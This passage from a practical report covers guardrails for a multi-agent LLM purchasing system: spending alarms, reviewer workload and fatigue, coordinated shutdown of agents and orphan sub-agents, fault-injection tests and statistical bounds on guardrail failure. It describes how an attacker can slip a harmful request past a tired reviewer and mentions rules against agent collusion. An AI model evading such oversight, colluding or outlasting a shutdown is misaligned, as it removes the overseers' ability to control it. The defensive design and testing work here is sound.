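| Threshold | Time until the alarm | False alarms a day | Spent before the alarm | Spent if someone responds 15 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 messages | 7 minutes | 2.7 | $5.60 | $17.60 |
| 46 messages | 10.5 minutes | 0.16 | $8.40 | $20.40 |
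| 75 messages (three times the baseline) | 25 minutes | Almost none | $20.00 | $32.00 |

The fifteen pairs, each with its own baseline, produce 120 hourly counts in a working day. If the counts follow a bell curve, 2.3% of them exceed the warning threshold by chance and 0.13% exceed the critical threshold. The warning threshold saves $2.80 each time this fault occurs, but it also produces about 2.5 more false alarms a day, which take up 25 minutes of someone's time at ten minutes each. The software should therefore log warnings and call a person only at the critical threshold.

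Real traffic is less regular than a bell curve. If 15 orders arrive in the first ten minutes of every Monday and the rest of the hour is normal, the pair exchanges about 51 messages and the alarm goes off every week. A separate baseline for each hour of the week solves this, and Amazon's detection software adjusts for such patterns automatically. But an automatic baseline can also adjust to a slow fault. Traffic that grows by 5% a week doubles in about 14 weeks, perhaps without standing out from the week before. Also comparing traffic with a fixed average from the first month would reveal the growth.

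AWS also suggests multiples as initial thresholds, such as five times the average tokens for a session, three times the usual rate of tool calls, or twice the historical cost of a multi-agent workflow. It gives no data to support them, so they need checking against local records. Twice the department's average cost is $1.60 an order, but one useful order in a hundred costs more than $3.00, so this threshold would cause at least one false alarm a day.

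### The cost of a slow response

An alarm does little good if nobody responds. Suppose the false orders begin at 6 p.m., after a normal day's spending of $80. The daily cap of $200 stops them at 8.30 p.m., when they have cost $120. If the cap resets at midnight, they resume and cost another $200 by about 4.10 a.m. By the time staff arrive, the false orders have cost $320 and left no budget for that day's legitimate orders.

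When a fault is fast, almost all the money is lost between the alarm and the response. The agent in Mandiant's ledger case made about 250 calls a minute, costing at least $833 a minute. An alarm that needed 21 extra calls to trigger would have gone off within about five seconds, but if a person had taken another 15 minutes to respond, the agent would have spent another $12,500.

Software should therefore pause the agent first, and a person can then decide what happens next. At the critical threshold, the software would pause an agent by mistake about once every six working days, which someone can undo in minutes. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* likewise recommends automatic isolation, because an agent may otherwise run for hours before someone acts.

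### How many reviewers it would take

Having people read all the traffic may seem safer than relying on thresholds. The number of reviewers needed is

messages per hour × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer can work per hour.

Checking 200 messages an hour at two minutes each takes 400 minutes. If each person works 45 minutes of every hour, that comes to 8.9 people, so the department needs nine. If each costs $40 an hour, the department pays $360 an hour to supervise agents that spend $10. Those nine people could still miss the false shortage, because each message in it looks normal.

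Checking ten times the traffic would take 89 reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers areas such as patent examination and court filings, argues that hiring increases review capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound.

Reviewers who repeatedly approve an agent's requests also stop paying close attention to them, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Beyond a certain workload, asking for more reviews could make a system less safe.

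*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires while checking 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The reviewer judged the first 25 actions perfectly, then reliability fell by two percentage points with each further action, down to 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the risky ones got through. When software sent only the 64% it rated riskiest, 42% of the risky actions got through, including those the software had wrongly allowed. The simulation shows that a department can't assume each extra review adds safety, but it doesn't show how many reviews a real person can handle, because no people took part and the result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue.

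An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let a harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a policy that sent only 26%, no harmful action got through until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless ones. If a supplier's messages suddenly produce dozens of exceptions, this should therefore trigger a pause rather than just add requests to the queue.

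### Deciding what people should read

Triage means sorting the traffic so that people review only what needs their judgement. Fixed rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, such as a stock check. People should review expensive, irreversible or unfamiliar actions. The department's daily workload might then look like this:

| Items for review | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
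|---|---|---|---|
| Orders above $1,000 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Requests with a field marked "unknown" | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Complete orders chosen at random | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Critical alarms | 0.16 | 10 | 2 |

This takes 68 minutes, which one person can fit in alongside other work. The random sample should consist of whole orders, because a single message rarely shows whether the agents did what the employee asked.

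Sampling can take weeks to catch a common fault and is unlikely to catch a rare one in that time. If a fault affects a share f of orders, the chance that a sample of n orders includes at least one faulty order is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With two orders sampled each working day, a fault in 5% of orders has a 40% chance of appearing in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. A fault in one order in a thousand has only a 4% chance of appearing within four weeks. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault when it appears.

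A language model could read all the traffic cheaply. Reading 1,600 messages a day, at 500 tokens each and $4 per million tokens, would cost $3.20 a day, plus the cost of the model's instructions and replies. But the model may make the same mistakes as the agents, and it can't tell that a stock figure is false if the messages agree on it. It is more useful for choosing extra orders for people to review than for clearing orders they would otherwise check.

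Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If the department set this at 30 decisions a day, the 20 or so in the table would leave room for about 10 more on a busy day. When the queue is full, the gateway should delay low-priority orders until someone is free, and never approve them automatically. The department should also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agents. If the average review of a large order falls from two minutes to ten seconds, the reviewer has probably stopped reading. Reviewers also need the authority to pause an agent themselves.

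### Stopping the agents

Stopping one agent may leave its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and programs running. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a coordinated shutdown for agents under test, and most of it applies equally to agents at work. Neither Lu nor AWS reports measurements of how well such procedures work, but the reasons for each step are easy to follow. In the purchasing department, the steps would be:

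1. Pause new work. The gateway refuses new orders and new sub-agents, and an administrator turns off scheduled jobs. Some programs start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from an agent, so the administrator has to disable these triggers before stopping anything.
2. Preserve records. Software copies the agents' memory, open sessions and pending actions, which may disappear once the agents stop. If copying takes two minutes, the false orders cost another $1.60 in that time, but an agent as fast as the one in the ledger case would spend almost $1,700. With a fault like that, the department should revoke credentials first and accept that it may lose some evidence.
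3. Revoke credentials. If someone stops an agent but leaves its credentials valid, the agent can restart with the same permissions. Revocation can also do too much, since agents that share a key all lose access together. Temporary credentials may keep working until they expire unless each service checks for revocation.
4. Stop the orchestrator. A separate program should do this, because a faulty orchestrator may not respond to a message. Work that depends on the orchestrator will start to fail, so the department needs a fallback, such as an employee who places urgent orders by hand.
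5. Pass the stop to sub-agents. An orchestrator should normally stop its own sub-agents, but this one has now lost its credentials and shut down. The gateway therefore has to find them through the parent-task field and stop them itself. It will miss any sub-agent with an incomplete record, and staff may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of catching it. A supplier's agent may ignore a cancellation, so someone should phone the supplier.
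6. Let orphans expire. An orphan is a sub-agent that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. The department can give each sub-agent a ten-minute permission that the gateway renews only while its parent is running. A limit of 60 minutes of active time is not enough, because an orphan that is waiting for a reply uses none of it. If the permission is too short, however, a brief network fault will end useful work.
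7. Check that everything has stopped. A program that played no part in the shutdown looks for running processes, pending tasks and credentials that still work. It can confirm only what it checks, so the list should include the shared systems as well as the gateway.
8. Restart in stages. AWS recommends that more than one person approve a restart. They should first correct the stock sheet and any agent memory that repeats the false shortage, or the fault will return. The department could then allow five orders, 25 and finally the normal number, with a lower spending cap at each early stage. After a day's stoppage, 100 orders will be waiting. If the gateway released them together, they would need 1,600 messages, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at ten a minute and set off the alarms again.

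AWS advises practising the isolation steps every three months. A shutdown doesn't cancel orders already placed. Before restarting, staff should therefore use the payment service's records to list every open commitment, then contact suppliers about any the department doesn't want.

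## Testing guardrails and judging the evidence for them

An organisation should test its guardrails before relying on them, because a wrong setting or a missing run identifier can disable a limit without anyone noticing. The test is to cause known faults in a closed environment and record how quickly the limits stop them and how much useful work the limits interrupt.

### Increasing the scale in stages

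*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the predecessor of Reid and colleagues' study, recommends moving from simulation to a closed test, then a small pilot, then monitored deployment. For the purchasing department, the stages could be:

1. Run the orchestrator and three other agents in a closed environment. Simple programs stand in for the suppliers and the payment service, so no message leaves the department and no order is real.
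2. Run all twelve agents there, with many orders at once.
3. Process five real orders a day, with a person approving every purchase.
4. Increase to 25 orders a day and then 100, while recording the same measures.

Finding no problems with four agents at the first stage is weak evidence about twelve at the second, because the number of pairs rises from six to 66. At each stage, the agents need the same model, prompts, tools and limits they will have in live use. A new tool or a reworded prompt in effect creates a different agent, which the department has to test again. If two stages give different results, the department should find out why before adding more orders.

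A pilot can look better than the deployment that follows it, because people who approve every purchase during the pilot may correct misunderstandings between agents before these cause visible harm. Nobody will approve every purchase once the agents place 100 orders a day.

### Faults to introduce

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Endless exchange | Tell one agent to answer every question and another to query every answer | The gateway ends the exchange after 20 turns |
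| Failing tool | Make the stock database return a permanent error | The gateway refuses the fourth identical request |
| Contradictory result | Show 6 laptops in the stock sheet and 46 in the delivery records | The order waits until a person or a fresh stock count settles the number |
| Simultaneous delegation | Start three sub-agents whose jobs together cost more than the run's cap | Spending stays within $6.00 |

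Testers can use software to introduce such faults without changing the agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that intervenes when an agent sends or receives a message, uses a tool or calls a model. The program marks the affected step in the log so that testers can trace the fault's effects.

Testers who deliberately introduce faults have to confirm that each one occurred. Otherwise, a run that crashed early could count as a success for the guardrail. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Some runs ended before reaching the message to be disrupted, so the analysis covers only the 15,882 in which the fault occurred.

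Contradictory or incomplete results need the closest inspection because the run may continue normally. Of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure because the agent should have rejected the message, even though the final answer was correct. The percentages therefore include some cases in which a user would have noticed nothing wrong.

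Reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The department could plant two faulty orders a week among the real ones, as long as software blocks the planted orders after review.

### What to measure

Four measures cover both the harm that a guardrail prevents and the harm it causes:

- Overshoot is the amount spent above the cap. The highest value matters more than the average, which can hide one very expensive run.
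- Time to stop runs from the moment a run reaches its limit until the last paid call ends, including calls by sub-agents. For loops, the tester should also note when the fault began, since a slow loop may take an hour to reach any limit.
- The share of legitimate runs stopped comes from normal orders with no fault in them.
- Task success lost is the fall in the number of normal orders that the agents complete correctly. It can exceed the number of stopped runs, because an agent that has to answer early may finish with a wrong result.

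To measure the last two, the department can replay past orders with and without the limits. Using the same orders both times gives a more precise comparison than using different ones, because difficult orders affect both results equally.

### A test of simultaneous delegation

Suppose the department has reached the second stage and tests its $6.00 cap on a run. The orchestrator starts three sub-agents at once. Each may make 25 calls at ten cents and has instructions to use them all, so together they would spend $7.50. The department decides in advance that the cap passes if spending never exceeds it, the run stops within 30 seconds, at most 1% of normal orders are stopped, and task success falls by at most one percentage point. It causes this overspending fault 20 times and replays 200 past orders. Without limits, the agents complete 188 of these orders correctly. All results here are invented.

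| How the gateway checks the cap | Highest spending with the fault | Time to stop | Normal orders stopped | Normal orders correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance read once, before each job | $7.50 | 40 seconds | Not tested | Not tested |
| Whole job reserved in advance | $5.00 | Third job never starts | 112 of 200 | 83 of 200 |
| Each call reserved in advance | $6.00 | 8 seconds | 0 of 200 | 187 of 200 |

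With one balance check per job, all three sub-agents start and the run exceeds its budget by $1.50, or 25%. The department adjusts the gateway without paying for replays.

Reserving money for the whole job removes the overshoot, so a tester who measured only overshoot would have chosen this version. But it makes the system unusable, because more than half of the orders stop. Many normal orders also start three sub-agents, which would reserve $7.50 between them even if they went on to spend less than a dollar, so the gateway refuses the third.

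Reserving each call meets the criteria in the test. The cap can't have caused the one missing correct order, because the gateway refused nothing in those 200 orders, and a model can answer differently the second time. The fault still wastes $6.00 because all three sub-agents stop before they finish, but the department chose to accept that loss when it set the cap. The trials and replays cost less than $850 in total, about as much as eleven normal days.

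The run with contradictory stock figures gives a worse result. The orchestrator relies on the sheet and orders 40 laptops although 46 are already in the building. The run costs 80 cents and stays within every limit. The department should reject any version in which the ordering agent can act on conflicting figures, however well the cap works.

A check on the evidence can catch this fault, as long as it uses an independent source. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 72 of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 34, and no run could be recovered by both methods. When the same corruption also affected every other source of the evidence, none of 18 runs recovered. So if the sheet is wrong, asking the stock agent to repeat its answer would not help.

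The study also found that restricting contacts can make a system more vulnerable to faults. When evidence could reach the deciding agent by two routes, 53.0% of the disrupted runs succeeded, compared with about 3% in arrangements with one route. The second route helped only if the fault came after the evidence had been produced and sent along both. The researchers caused the faults themselves, so the figures don't measure how often messages go missing in practice. But a department that removes a link from its contact map should repeat the test with a lost message.

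### What a test without failures shows

A guardrail that passes every trial may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p each time and the n trials are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

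| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a guardrail with a true failure rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

The 20 fault trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%. The 200 replayed orders don't quite show that the department's own criterion is met either, because the true share of normal orders stopped could be as high as 1.5%. Another 100 replays without a stop would lower that upper limit to 1% and cost about $80. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise gives 299 as the number of trials needed for a less than 5% chance of wrongly passing a system that fails 1% of the time.

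Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the guardrail has to act. If one order a day develops a fault that only the cap can stop, the cap will let one through about every 20 working days. The $200 daily cap would then limit the loss. But if both caps read the same ledger, one fault in the ledger makes both fail, so the department can't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

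Passing a test that allows no failures also depends partly on luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, required 100 trials without a safety abort. On one task, a first attempt passed with no aborts and another failed with one, although the two results are almost the same evidence. Re-running borderline cases on 300 new layouts separated the skills that almost never aborted from those that aborted 3% to 4% of the time. The department could likewise run more trials after one failure in 100, unless the failure was severe.

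Simulated failure rates also tend to need correction for real use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying them by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles the real setting. With a factor of three, a simulated rate of 2% becomes 6%. If a test produces no failures, the corrected rate is zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate instead gives a more cautious figure, about 15% after 60 trials without a failure, although the choice of factor is a matter of judgement.

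### Why sixty runs of one scenario are not sixty trials

The formula applies only to independent trials, and repeated runs of one scenario don't count as independent trials of other scenarios. Suppose the department runs the same laptop order 60 times with the same database error. An ordinary counter will refuse the fourth request every time, so the 59 repeat runs add almost no evidence. They don't show what happens when the model rewords the request or a supplier's agent keeps asking questions.

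When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends on how many of the trials are independent. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran 281 coding-agent solutions to 110 tasks under a restriction and found no failures caused by the restriction. It counts only some of these solutions, from 25 tasks, as exposed to the restriction. The upper bound on the failure rate of exposed solutions is 4.95% if each counts as an independent trial, but if only the 25 tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%.

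For the department, running twelve scenarios five times each also makes 60 runs. If none fail, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that can defeat the limit is 22%, compared with 4.9% for 60 different scenarios run once each. Some repetition is still useful, because a model may handle the same order well four times and badly the fifth. A reasonable plan is to run many scenarios once and repeat the most expensive ones.

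Even sixty different scenarios represent only the situations the tester drew them from. Orders from June won't include the rush before a new term, and nobody can sample at random from faults that haven't happened yet. The bound also doesn't apply to a hostile supplier, who will look for the one message that gets through. For rare failures, *Risk Analysis Techniques* therefore recommends testing with deliberate attacks and disruptions in preference to repeating normal conditions many times.

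### A scale of evidence

Published evidence about guardrails ranges from advertising to controlled comparisons:

- A vendor's claim describes what a product should do. A failure rate of "0%" is hard to interpret without the number of trials, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that it may not even mean zero failures if the developer rounded it.
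- A single incident shows that a failure can happen.
- A collection of incidents shows that it recurs in different systems. It gives no failure rate unless someone also counted the runs that went well.
- A laboratory comparison shows how much difference a guardrail makes under conditions that the researchers chose.
- A comparison in live use shows the difference in real work, including the useful work that the guardrail prevents.

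Even a large number of incidents can show only that a problem exists, not that a guardrail fixes it. Khan's 63 overruns show that agents exceed budgets, but only the separate experiments show that reservation prevents this. The table lists these two kinds of evidence separately.

| Guardrail | Evidence that the problem occurs | Evidence that the guardrail works |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps with reservation | Collection of incidents | Laboratory comparison by a tool's developer |
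| Rate limits with coordinated retries | Single incident | Laboratory comparison, mostly with a simulated provider |
| Limits on turns and delegation depth | Collection of incidents | Vendor's demonstration |
| Contact through an orchestrator | Laboratory comparison | Laboratory comparison, with little effect on success |
| Structured messages and evidence checks | Collection of recorded failures | Laboratory comparison |
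| Narrowed permissions and payment mandates | Laboratory cases | Reasoning only |
| Rules against collusion | Laboratory comparison | Laboratory comparisons with conflicting results |
| Checks on offers before they go out | Laboratory comparison | Laboratory comparison with invented buyers |
| Monitoring and alarms | Single incidents | Laboratory test of detection, vendors' advice on thresholds |
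| Coordinated shutdown | Reasoning only | Written procedures without measurements |

A guardrail can rank low on the scale and still be strong. A payment service with a working $100 limit will refuse a payment of $101, and no one needs an experiment to know that. Experiments matter more when the result depends on how a model behaves, as with instructions not to collude.

None of the agent experiments behind the table compares a company's real work with and without a guardrail. The studies of stock exchange fees come closest because they covered real markets. However, the traders used older kinds of software.

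The department could run its own comparison by randomly assigning orders to a $3.00 or a $6.00 cap, with the daily cap covering both groups. Each group would have 1,000 orders over four weeks. The lower cap should stop about ten useful orders and the higher one almost none, so the department would soon see the drawback of a tight cap. Measuring its benefit would take longer because, with one runaway a week, the department would need about 20 weeks to see ten in each group.

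### How many organisations use such limits

A survey suggests that many companies lack even general rules for AI spending. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* reports that 56% of companies in Gartner's April 2026 survey of 1,300 senior marketers were introducing AI tools without clear usage policies. Marketing leaders were also less likely to set financial controls on their teams' use of AI.

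The sample may be broader than Digiday describes. Gartner (2026) describes a survey of 1,303 respondents between January and April, from several business functions at organisations with at least $50 million in annual revenue. The size and dates match those Digiday gives, and comparing marketing leaders with others would require respondents from outside marketing. But Gartner's release doesn't include the 56% figure, so the two may be different surveys. The release reports that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's function had spent on AI in 2025, which leaves them without a baseline for setting a cap.

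Fewer than half of the 353 data and AI leaders in another Gartner survey had financial guardrails, according to People Matters' *Only 20% of AI leaders worry about rising costs*. CFO Dive reports that in a survey of 300 US executives by WitnessAI, an AI security company, 68% said at least some AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and 30% said unmanaged or poorly governed use had led to overruns. Gartner sells advice on managing AI and WitnessAI sells products for controlling it, so both benefit if companies worry about their AI controls.

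The published results of these surveys cover AI use in general and don't show how many companies limit messages, sub-agents or delegation between agents. The number of companies that might need such limits appears to be growing. CFO Dive cites a KPMG report in which the share of organisations coordinating several agents across workflows rose from 9% to 18% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same report, 41% of respondents said they would consider rewarding employees for using more tokens, which would work against any cap.

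Companies can also have a policy without enforcing it, so if 56% have no clear policy, the other 44% don't necessarily use software to enforce theirs.

The advertising agencies in Digiday's report control token use to different degrees. PMG sets a daily limit on each user's tokens and may raise it for staff who often reach it. Dept introduced a gateway after some employees used 1.5 million tokens in a day. At $4 per million input tokens, that many tokens would cost $6.00 as input, which is the purchasing department's limit for a single order. The gateway chooses the model centrally, which controls the price of each call but not the number of calls. Rise logs every change its media-buying agents make, but the log doesn't show how many tokens each decision used.
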